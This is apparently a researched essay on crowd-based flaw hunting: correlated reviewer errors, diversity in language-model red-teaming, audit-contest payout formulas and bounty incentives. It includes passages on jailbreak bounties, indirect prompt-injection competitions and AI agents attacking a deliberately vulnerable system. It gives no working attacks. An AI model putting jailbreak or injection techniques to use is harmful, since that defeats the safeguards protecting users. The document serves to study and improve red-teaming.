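The formula for crowd size could still be useful if organisers applied it to people and scenarios instead of attacks. They should be able to count from a competition's logs how many people seriously tried a scenario on a given model and how many of them succeeded. If 3 out of 150 did, each had about a 2% chance, and an organiser drawing similar people would need 35 for an even chance of at least one success and 149 for a 95% chance. These figures would apply only to that model, that scenario and a similar amount of effort per person, but nobody would have to decide whether two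 attacks were the same. Dziemian and colleagues published how many people attacked each model and how many scenarios at least one of them broke, but not how many people broke each scenario.

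## Which differences between reviewers matter

A second reviewer adds little if they miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose two reviewers each find half of the flaws in a contract. If their results are independent, the second finds half of what the first missed, and together they find 75%. If they find the same flaws, the total stays at 50%. If each finds what the other misses, the total is 100%.

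Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer has probability p of finding a flaw, and r is the correlation between their results (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the chance that both miss it is

(1 − p)² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each find 50% of the flaws and the correlation between their results is 0.4, both miss 35% of the flaws, so the pair finds 65%. A difference in training, nationality or software therefore helps the sponsor only if it leads the reviewers to miss different flaws.

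### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each answer by a vote among the programs' outputs. The predicted reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

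Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

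Programmers with varied backgrounds still made the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programmers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers work with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

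Supporters of the voting method objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics preferred, had reached the same conclusion. They had never concluded that voting was useless. Groups of three programs failed about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a single program.

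Reviewers may have the same blind spots as programmers, even though reviewing a program is a different task from writing one. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They thought the people who design tests probably make the same mistakes as the programmers. An audit reviewer could likewise accept a wrong assumption because they would have made it themselves.

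*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how differently two programs are written from whether they fail on the same inputs. People making claims about diverse crowds often overlook this distinction and assume that people who differ from one another will miss different flaws. Organisers usually have in mind differences in technical speciality and method, knowledge of a language or subject, or personal background, and the evidence for these is very uneven.

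### Technical speciality and method

The contest analyses described so far give little evidence of how much reviewers' specialities matter, though audit platforms often advertise them. Maillart and colleagues argued for varied habits of thought, but had data on rewards and not on what each researcher knew. The solo findings of Honig's leading reviewers could have come from specialists or from good generalists who happened to look in different places. Immunefi's invitation-only contest had no comparison group of unmatched reviewers.

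The benefit of mixing specialities is plausible but unmeasured. A proper test would sort flaws by type and check whether reviewers who made solo findings of one type in past contests make more of that type in later ones.

The experts who got further than bounty participants against Anthropic's classifiers used automated tools, but their effort may explain their success just as well.

### Language and subject knowledge

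A reviewer who can't read Korean has almost no chance of recognising a failure that appears only in Korean. It is much harder to say how many failures are like that, or how many experts an organiser needs to find them.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early red-teaming exercises on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event mostly stayed in areas where attacks succeeded easily, so harder areas may have gone untested. Handpicked experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. But the experts also had more time and fewer restrictions, and a crowd with the same advantages might have explored more widely. The paper recommends that organisers record how diverse a team is and what its members know, but it didn't measure the effect of either.

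For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. They argue that companies often don't see risks to vulnerable users until a product is released, and that red teams should draw on research with users. The argument is reasonable and based on experience, but interviews can't show how many more failures such a team would find. A study cited in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct support. In that study, medical professionals identified clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

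### Judging harm to one's own group

Of these differences, only personal background has been studied in a large comparison. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with an unnamed language model in January 2024. A program assembled each red-teamer's instructions from several settings, including the rule to break, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out about half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the rest. Two people judged each conversation, and a third stepped in if they disagreed strongly.

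| | Group members | Outsiders | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who saw a violation, hate speech | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Judges who saw a violation, stereotypes | 44% | 41% | No |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |

For the two topics together, group members saw a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Only 17% of these conversations had both member and outsider judges, so the two groups were mostly judging different conversations. Still, background seems to have affected whether people recognised hate speech. Members were more likely than outsiders to object when a conversation only alluded to their group or used a "positive" stereotype.

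People's backgrounds made no clear difference to whether they could produce a violation, so an organiser could let anybody attack and have members of the affected group do the judging. But one group or the other may still have a modest advantage in attacking, and the study covered only English and people living in the United States.

### Telling people where to look

The assigned instructions had a clearer effect on what the crowd examined. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations into 20 themes, using samples from STAR and two older exercises, one by Anthropic and the other a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. Gender bias, racism and medical topics dominated STAR, as the instructions intended. Its attacks were also spread fairly evenly across the targeted groups, except for a few groups that lacked enough recruits.

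The crowd focused on different themes in STAR, but not on a wider range of them. The three most common themes made up 56% of the STAR sample, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Weidinger and colleagues fairly describe the advantage as more intentional control over the target area. They compared separate datasets, so other differences between the exercises could also have affected the themes.

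The assignments did show that the model's behaviour towards some combinations of race and gender was not just the sum of its behaviour towards each separately. Testing one characteristic at a time would have missed this.

All three crowds neglected the kind of conversation that ordinary users complained about most. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of a sample of conversations that users of an AI system had flagged, but less than 1% of the red-team conversations. Some users may have flagged answers that were unhelpful rather than harmful. Still, the three crowds left much the same gap despite having different members and instructions, so a similar fourth crowd would probably have left it too.

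### The cost to participants

Kim and colleagues asked 20 current or former students of regional South Korean universities to test AI systems for stereotypes about people like them. South Koreans often look down on such universities, and a biased answer about their graduates can look like a fair judgement of merit. Each participant had 45 minutes, and together they made 82 attempts. They rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Many participants drew on discrimination they had experienced or feared.

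This shows that people with no background in AI can do the work, but not that they do it better than outsiders, because there was no outside group to compare them with and the participants judged their own success.

The psychological harm is better documented. Distress and negative feelings rose during the session, each by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less highly of their group's standing, although their personal self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. This happened even though Kim and colleagues had screened out seven applicants who seemed at risk and had included a meditation break and a debriefing in the session.

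Nobody reported lasting distress, and 14 participants wanted more time. Some said protecting others from biased AI gave them a sense of purpose. The study doesn't show how much of the distress came from belonging to the group, since outsiders might also find an hour of hostile text upsetting. Moving group members from attacking to judging might not spare them this distress, because judges have to read the same answers.

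### Whether a hundred copies of a model make a crowd

Many contest entrants now run AI agents, so a large crowd may make far fewer independent searches than its headcount suggests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

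Changing the tool helped only slightly. When two programs each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Having the programs vote in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

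Statisticians can express this kind of overlap as an effective number of independent voters. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. People's errors seem to be less correlated, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

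These figures apply to voting and averaging, where shared errors do the most damage. In a search for flaws, one success is enough, so an agent that usually repeats the others can still be useful if it occasionally finds something new. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each on the same code. The combinations together found 265 confirmed flaws, but none found more than 60% of them, and 14% were found by only one model. On average, one run of a combination found between 68% and 91% of what its two runs found together.

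Using several different models may therefore be better value than running one model repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws, telling them which files to read. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, while one run of each of the four best models would be expected to find 68. The gain is small, but variety could also save money. Twelve runs spread over three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with $128 for the four runs of the best model.

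However, the ten models also shared many blind spots. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance that all ten would overlook any given flaw after four runs each was so small that they should have missed none of the 95. They missed 11, nine of them in programs written in the language C. The true overlap is probably worse, because every flaw in the test was one that an AI system had originally found. (Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, the company that makes that system.)

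Other comparisons found less variety. *QuiLL* (2025) reports that different models detected largely the same flaws. Its examples are published flaws from 2023, which the models may have seen in training, whereas Galea Curmi and Wilde used code whose flaws were not yet public. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested repairing flaws instead of finding them. Only two of the 56 flaws were fixable by exactly one of the 14 models.

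The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Neither paper tested audit contests, but if the pattern holds there, entrants who all switch to the best model will each find more bugs but fewer that the others miss.

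Suppose a model reliably finds half of the flaws in a contract and never finds the rest. A hundred entrants who run it and submit its output will all find the same half. One more reviewer, with an independent 20% chance of finding each flaw, would raise the total to 60% on average. That reviewer would rank last in the contest on total findings, but would add more than 99 of the model's users, who only repeat what the first one found.

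Entrants who use the same model can still produce different findings by giving it different tools or instructions, or by checking its work themselves. The studies described here did not measure how much this reduces overlap in an actual contest. An organiser could ask entrants which model they used, then compare the overlap among users of the same model with the overlap between users of different models.

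### Varied approaches and successful ones

An agent that behaves differently every time isn't necessarily a better searcher. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a practice system with three deliberately weak services. The study counted how many different sequences of stages each model went through and how often it broke into all three services:

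| Model | Different sequences in 100 runs | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 85 |

Of the three comparable models, the most successful was the least varied. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, isn't comparable because server failures cut short 39 of its runs and it ran with a different randomness setting.

Much of the difference came from whether the models finished the task. Qwen often stopped too early, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes ran out of steps. Both models are also old, and the target was easy. A model could do very well by repeating one good approach because there were only three known weaknesses to find. On code with dozens of unknown flaws, repeating one approach might miss most of them, but Erdem's experiment couldn't test that.

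## How to pay for findings that few people make

If a contest paid for every report in full, much of the prize pool would go to duplicate reports, especially if many entrants ran the same AI model. Audit platforms therefore pay each reviewer less for a flaw when more people report it. A reviewer who is the only one to find a serious flaw can earn hundreds of times as much as one who finds an equally serious flaw that everyone else also reports.

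### Ten shares for a High

Code4rena's *Awarding* explains how the platform divided a prize pool. Reviewers earned shares for their findings, and each share was worth the same amount of money. A High that only one person reported was worth 10 shares, and a Medium 3. If n people reported the same High, each of them received

10 × 0.85^(n − 1) / n

shares. Dividing by n splits the flaw's value equally among the people who found it. The factor 0.85^(n − 1) also shrinks that value by 15% for every finder after the first.

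| People who report the High | Shares for the flaw | Shares for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 7.23 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.23 |

With a plain equal split, ten finders would get one share each. Code4rena gave them less than a quarter of that.

The 15% reduction was meant to discourage Sybil accounts, which are extra accounts that one person opens to collect more than one share of a reward. A reviewer who reported a solo High from two accounts would receive 4.25 shares on each, or 8.5 in total, instead of 10. With an equal split and no reduction, the two accounts would still have received 10 shares in total.

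Code4rena also wanted its rules to encourage teamwork. Two reviewers who found the same high-severity flaw split 10 shares if they reported it as a team, compared with a total of 8.5 if they reported it separately. But the public record then lists one finder instead of two, so the flaw looks harder to find than it was.

Code4rena gave 30% more shares to the person whose report judges chose to publish. In its example of a high-severity bug found by three people, that person earned $1,040 and the other two earned $800 each. A solo finder received the bonus without competition, so a high-severity bug found by only one person was worth 13 shares instead of 10.

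Another of the platform's examples has two high-severity flaws, one reported once and the other 19 times. The solo finder earned $4,799 of the $5,000 awarded, or 96%, while a duplicate with full credit earned $17. Fifteen of the 19 duplicates got only partial credit, and the lowest payments were about $4.

Code4rena set aside a further 10% of the High and Medium pool as a "Hunter bonus" for the reviewer with the best record on rare findings. A flaw with fewer than five reports counted for 10 points if it was High or 3 if it was Medium, divided by the number of reports. A High with four reports therefore added 2.5 points. Another 10%, the "Gatherer bonus", went to the reviewer who found the most High and Medium flaws, however common they were. It gave thorough reviewers some reward for findings that earned almost nothing under the main formula.

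### Does the rule make hard flaws worth looking for?

A reviewer decides where to look before knowing how many others will find the same thing. If N reviewers search independently and each has probability p of finding a certain High, Code4rena's rule pays each of them on average

(10 / N) × [(1 − 0.15p)^N − (1 − p)^N] / 0.85

shares. With an equal split, the average is (10 / N) × [1 − (1 − p)^N], which is 10 shares times the chance that anybody finds the flaw, divided among the reviewers. For a crowd of 100, the two rules give very different results:

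| Chance that each reviewer finds the flaw | Average shares, equal split | Average shares, Code4rena's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.100 | 0.00005 |

With an equal split, reviewers do better by looking for easy flaws. Under Code4rena's rule, however, a flaw that 1 in 100 reviewers would find pays about twice as much on average as one that 10 in 100 would find, and a flaw that half the reviewers would find pays almost nothing.

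But these averages don't include search time. If looking for the hardest flaw takes three times as long as looking for the 1-in-10 flaw, the easier one pays better per hour again. The search for the hardest flaw also fails 99 times out of 100, which matters to somebody who lives on contest winnings.

The rule also works only when a contest turns up more than one flaw. Shares set only the relative value of findings, so if a contest produces a single High and no Mediums, the reviewers who found it split all the money for serious flaws, no matter how many reviewers there are. Finding the same flaw as many others reduces a reviewer's pay most when the money can go to other, rarer findings instead.

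### The rules on other platforms

Sherlock gave 5 points for a High and 1 for a Medium, and reduced the value of a flaw by 10% instead of 15% for each additional report. CodeHawks' *Payouts* has the same formula. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* covers AgentArena, where AI agents compete to audit code. A High there starts at 16 points and a Medium at 8. Each duplicate subtracts one point, and the agents that reported the flaw split the rest equally.

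The next table shows what each finder of a High receives, as a percentage of what a solo finder would have received:

| Platform | Value of a solo High in solo Mediums | Two finders | Three finders | Ten finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | 3.3 | 43% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Sherlock and CodeHawks | 5 | 45% | 27% | 3.9% |
| Cantina | 3.3 | 45% | 27% | 3.9% |
| AgentArena | 2 | 47% | 29% | 4.4% |
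| Equal split, for comparison | – | 50% | 33% | 10% |

Cantina's row follows the examples in its documentation rather than the formulas, which contradict them. One page divides the full points by 1 + 0.8 × (n − 1), which would give two finders of a High 5.6 points each, but its example gives them 4.5. Another page uses 0.9^(n − 1) without dividing by the number of finders. Both pages list 2.7 points each for three finders of a High, which matches Sherlock's reduction with a starting value of 10. With ten finders, the first formula would give each person about three times as many points as the rule that fits the examples.

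HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* divides the pool by severity first, with 40% for Critical flaws, 30% for High and 15% for Medium, and then accounts for the number of finders. This prevents a Medium found by one person from taking money away from a Critical found by many. It also weakens the reward for rarity, because the finders of a contest's only Critical share the full 40%, however many of them there are.

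Some platforms reward speed. Sherlock reserved 3% of payouts for the first person to report each valid flaw, and divided this money by the same formula as the rest. In its example of a $100,000 contest, the only person to report one high-severity flaw gets an extra $2,292, while the first of four people to report another gets an extra $418. Since the only finder of a flaw is always first, much of this "first blood" money is another bonus for rarity.

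Platforms also try to deter invalid reports, and the method affects which findings are worth submitting. Sherlock withheld payment until a reviewer had submitted at least two valid reports and at least 20% of their reports were valid. Reviewers could meet the 20% threshold with four invalid reports for every valid one, so they could still take a chance on an unusual idea.

Immunefi instead charges a fee for each report, which it says reduces spam. A fee discourages the reports that pay least. If Code4rena had charged $20, a reviewer expecting $17 for a duplicate would have lost money by submitting it. The sponsor would lose little without the nineteenth copy of a report, but fewer duplicates would make an obvious flaw look rarer in the published results.

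### Pools that grow with the worst flaw

Immunefi's contests can also change the size of the pool according to what reviewers find. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) gives the terms of a contest for the blockchain Base that ran in April and May 2026. A second Immunefi page, also titled *Audit Comp* (2026), gives the terms for Firedancer, a program that helps run the Solana blockchain.

| Worst flaw found | Pool for Base | Pool for Firedancer |
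|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Low | $30,000 | $250,000 |
| Medium | $70,000 | $250,000 |
| High | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| Critical | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under these terms, a sponsor does not pay a million dollars for a contest that finds no serious flaws in its code. Immunefi says one in three of its contests paid less than the maximum.

A prize pool that grows with the severity of the worst flaw found is an imprecise way to reward the person who finds it. If reviewers in the Firedancer contest had found only high-severity flaws and another reviewer had then reported a critical one, the pool would have grown by $500,000. That reviewer would have had to share the increase with everyone else who had a valid finding, including people who had found only a low-severity flaw.

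The sponsor could have saved half a million dollars by persuading the judges to rate that flaw High, which is a strong reason to have someone other than the sponsor decide severity.

Both contests also reserved 30% of the maximum pool for members of Immunefi's All Star programme. An unknown reviewer could therefore earn less than an established one for the same rare finding, which is a poor way to attract the "dark horses" that audit platforms praise.

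In both contests, duplicate reports counted until the developers publicly disclosed a fix, which they could do during the contest. Early fixes reward people who report quickly and distort the count of finders. A flaw fixed on the second day might have only two reporters because nobody else had time to submit it.

### Rare flaws that are neither harmful nor hard to find

The number of people who report a flaw doesn't measure how much harm it could do or how hard it was to find. A flaw that lets anybody steal the deposits is no less dangerous because nineteen people noticed it. And a flaw might have only one reporter because it was in a dull file that nobody else opened. Len expects reviewers to pursue severe flaws in their own speciality and neglect the rest of the code, which is a reason to think this happens often.

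Severity weights partly account for harm, but the reduction for duplicates soon outweighs them. At Code4rena, a Medium reported by only one person earned 3 shares, more than each finder of a High received when three people reported it. Sherlock gave Highs a heavier weight, so it took four finders for each one's reward to fall below that of a solo Medium. Once nine people had reported the same High at Code4rena, they received less in total than one person with a solo Medium.

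These comparisons look less strange if sponsors pay for what each reviewer contributes rather than for the flaw itself. When nine people report the same High, the sponsor would have learned of it even if any one of them had not reported it, so even a small payment for a duplicate is generous. The same reasoning justifies paying well for an easy flaw in a neglected file, because the sponsor needed somebody to read that file.

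Taken to its limit, this principle would mean paying nothing for duplicates. Reviewers could then work carefully for weeks and earn nothing because someone else had found the same flaws, and many might stop entering. Small payments for duplicates reduce that risk a little.

None of the platforms pays directly for difficulty. They don't know how long a reviewer spent on a finding, and paying by the hour would reward slow reviewers. The share formulas also pay for finding a flaw but not for repairing it. Len notes that contest reviewers have no particular reason to work out the best fix.

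### One prize for a whole crowd

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which many people can look for one thing and the organiser decides how large a prize to offer. In the model in *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023), each person knows their own cost of searching and decides whether to search. Everyone who searches has the same chance q of success. If several succeed, one of them gets the whole prize at random, so on average each receives as much as if they had split it equally.

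People search only if their cost is below some threshold. If F is the share of people below it and n is the number invited, the chance that somebody succeeds is

1 − (1 − q × F)^n

This is the usual formula for a crowd, with q × F as the chance that any one person finds the flaw. But here F falls as n grows, because some people who would search in a smaller crowd don't think it worthwhile when they have more rivals for the prize.

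Gersbach and colleagues show that inviting more people can lower the chance of success. Even an unlimited crowd doesn't guarantee success unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching for its own sake.

A formula in Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, makes it possible to put numbers on this. If the prize is V, the cheapest possible search costs c, the flaw certainly exists and the crowd is very large, the average number of people who search, k, satisfies

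k × c = V × (1 − e^(−q × k))

The left side is what the searchers spend in total, and the right side is the prize times the chance that somebody wins it. People keep joining until the two are equal. If the cheapest search costs $1,000 and each searcher has a 10% chance, the results are:

| Prize | People who search | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or less | 0 | 0% |
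| $12,000 | 4 | 31% |
| $20,000 | 16 | 80% |
| $40,000 | 39 | 98% |

In this example, which uses invented costs and probabilities, a search costs $1,000 and a lone searcher has a 10% chance of winning. A $10,000 prize attracts nobody because even that person would only break even on average. Raising the prize from $12,000 to $20,000 would more than double the chance of success, while inviting another thousand people would barely change it. Advertising for more entrants therefore can't make up for a prize that is too small.

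AI agents can search a typical project for a few dollars. In the model, a large supply of nearly free searchers would make discovery almost certain. That result assumes that the searchers succeed or fail independently, but copies of one AI model tend to find and miss the same bugs.

Paying some reviewers to take part may also lead the others to work less. In their model, Gersbach and colleagues find that adding people who will search whatever the prize discourages others from searching, and that the overall chance of success can go up or down. Sherlock's paid lead reviewers roughly fit this description. A lead who is much better than the rest may still be worth the money.

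If the organiser has a fixed sum to offer, a single prize gives the best chance of discovery. If $20,000 is split into two prizes of $10,000 and only one person finds the flaw, that person gets $10,000 and the organiser keeps the rest. People can therefore expect to win less, so fewer of them search.

A single prize isn't always best for the organiser, however, who also cares about the cost. The two smaller prizes lead to less searching but also a lower average payout, and the saving may be worth a slightly lower chance of success. An organiser who can choose the amount doesn't need to split the prize to save money, since a smaller single prize works just as well.

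This result doesn't show that audit contests should adopt winner-takes-all prizes. In the main model, there is only one thing to find, but a contract may contain dozens of flaws. A single prize for the best overall performance would give most reviewers little reason to enter if they expected a star to win. Paying separately for each flaw, and paying more when only one reviewer finds it, is closer to running many small prize competitions.

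### Planting a flaw to attract searchers

Reviewers may skip a contest because they think the code is clean. If there is a 60% chance that a flaw exists, a $20,000 prize for finding it is worth only as much to a searcher as a $12,000 prize for a flaw that certainly exists. In the example above, this lowers the chance of finding the flaw, if it exists, from 80% to 31%. Well-audited code may therefore attract the least attention even when it still contains a serious flaw.

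In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organiser plant a flaw and offer a reward for finding it. The planted flaw is useless in itself, but it guarantees that there is something to win. They prove that one planted flaw is enough. Its only purpose is to attract searchers, and the easiest flaw to find attracts the most people per dollar, so the organiser has no reason to split the money among several.

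In the extreme case, the organiser offers the whole $20,000 for finding a planted flaw that every searcher will find. About 20 people then search, and they have an 86% chance of finding the real flaw if it exists. Planting a flaw helps most when the organiser's budget is small or when missing a real flaw would be very damaging.

In this model, a single decision to search covers every flaw in the code, but a real reviewer could find an easy planted flaw in an hour, claim the reward and leave. Reviewers would also have little reason to report a real flaw that paid nothing, so an organiser would have to offer substantial rewards for real flaws too.

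Researchers have also proposed planting flaws to measure how many a crowd misses. The same planted flaw can't both attract people and measure this well, because it has to be easy to find to attract people, but about as hard to find as the real flaws to give a useful measurement.

Contests already have less artificial ways of guaranteeing a reward. Base promised $20,000 even if nobody found a bug, and Sherlock paid its lead reviewers a fixed amount. These payments served part of the same purpose as planting a bug, without requiring the sponsor to put a mistake in its own code and remove it later.

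### When Google tripled its top reward

A change in Google's rewards tested whether paying more brings in better findings. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after leaving the amounts much the same since 2013. It didn't change rewards for the least important systems.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using 957 bugs from 487 researchers. The authors, most of them at Google, counted each bug once, however many people reported it, and excluded bugs from special grants and events.

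They measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the reward would double the number of bugs.

| | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
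| High or Critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Google's reviewers gave the "exceptional merit" label to reports of unusually high quality, and the number of these reports tripled. The total number of bugs rose by 37%, much less than the reward did. Perhaps researchers were already finding most of the easy bugs they could, and harder ones had not paid enough to be worth the work.

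The elasticity was highest, at 7.24, for bugs in Tier 0, the systems where a flaw could have global impact. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The published changes imply only about six such bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. Even so, the rate rose from one every three months to more than three a month. Some of that rise could be relabelling, because "Tier 0" appears in the new table of rewards but not in the old one, and Google may not have sorted earlier bugs the same way.

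Multiplying the averages in the table gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the increase and $202,000 after it. The difference works out to roughly $11,500 for each additional bug, which is high because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway. For a company of Google's size, finding a few more serious flaws in its most sensitive systems could easily justify this. A small project would need to target the increase more narrowly.

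The number of people submitting their first report each month stayed about the same after rewards rose, and most newcomers never found a valid bug. But a small group of the new arrivals found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive new arrivals came from Google's other bounty programmes. Existing participants also found more Tier 0 and exceptional-merit bugs than before.

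The study suggests that some researchers are professionals who go where the pay is best, while most participants report something they happened to notice and would do so for a modest reward. The data fit this account but can't confirm it, because the study had no information about participants' jobs or their work for other companies. The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than their predecessors, or they may have worked harder because the rewards were higher.

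It is also uncertain how much of the increase in bugs the rewards caused. The study tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, separate from any existing trend. It estimated a statistically significant jump of 2.3 a month for Tier 0 bugs (p = 0.028). The jump for exceptional merit was 4.0 a month, just short of significance (p = 0.067), and the estimate for all bugs was too uncertain to distinguish from chance (p = 0.27). Hard bugs can take months to find, so a real effect might not show up as a jump.

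Other changes at Google complicate the comparison. In October 2024, the company moved its Cloud products, which had produced about 40% of the bugs, into a separate programme with similar rewards. Without the Cloud bugs, the overall increase disappears, though the increases in Tier 0 and exceptional-merit bugs remain. A large grant also drew some of the best researchers away from the main programme that December, which may have hidden part of the effect.

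The study used two Google programmes with unchanged reward tables for comparison. Neither had a significant increase in any type of bug, but the average reward in these programmes rose by 76%. The rise may have come from a change in the mix of bugs or from more generous reviewers.

The authors knew of no major increases at competing companies in the same period, but they couldn't check every programme or the brokers who buy vulnerabilities for much larger sums. They also had no measure of how many bugs Google's software contained at any time. By late 2025, researchers were finding fewer Tier 0 and exceptional-merit bugs, possibly because they had already found the more accessible ones.

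There is fairly good evidence that higher rewards brought in more valuable bugs, but weak evidence that they brought in more bugs overall. The study can't show whether the valuable bugs were also rare in the sense that contest platforms use, because Google recorded how good each report was but not how many other people could have written it.

### What AI competitions and bounties reward

AI competitions have used several payment rules, and some reward reusing a working attack rather than finding a rare one. One example is a leaderboard that counts how many targets each person breaks. In the indirect prompt injection competition, one participant's family of similar attacks worked in 21 scenarios, whereas an audit contest might have paid for it only once.

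HackAPrompt, a public competition in 2023, gave higher scores for harder levels and shorter prompts. Rewarding short prompts is easy and produces neat examples, but it encourages people to shorten an attack that already works. Two people with the same idea could both score well.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge came closer to the audit formula. Teams earned more points for solving a level early, and the level's value fell as more teams solved it. Teams therefore had good reason to work on a level that no other team had solved.

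AI companies' own bounties have mostly paid for a first success or for severity. Companies revise these terms often, and the amounts that follow are from 2025:

- For its February demo, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A bounty that it opened in May paid up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.
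- OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get through all ten questions in its test of biological and chemical safeguards, and $10,000 to the first team to manage it with several different jailbreaks.
- Google opened a separate AI bounty in October with rewards of up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for the best reports. It covered security problems, such as an attack that makes an AI product take an action its user didn't authorise, and excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

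A prize for the first universal jailbreak fits the *Crowdsearch* model better than an audit contest does, because the company mainly wants to know whether anybody can find one. The company also decides in advance what counts as harmful and difficult, so it doesn't have to infer either from how many people succeed. But once somebody wins, the others have little reason to continue, so the company may never hear about a second, quite different jailbreak.

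These prizes reward rare failures only indirectly. Very few people can produce a universal jailbreak, but the first person to do it would earn the same amount even if many others were about to succeed. Someone who finds a strange and serious failure outside the list of questions may earn nothing. Google's terms allow for more unexpected findings because they describe types of harm rather than particular questions, but Google also pays according to the harm, not how many people could have found the failure.

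Of these schemes, only LLMail-Inject deliberately paid more for beating levels that few other teams beat. It measured rarity by counting the teams that had beaten each level, so the organisers didn't have to decide whether two attacks were the same.
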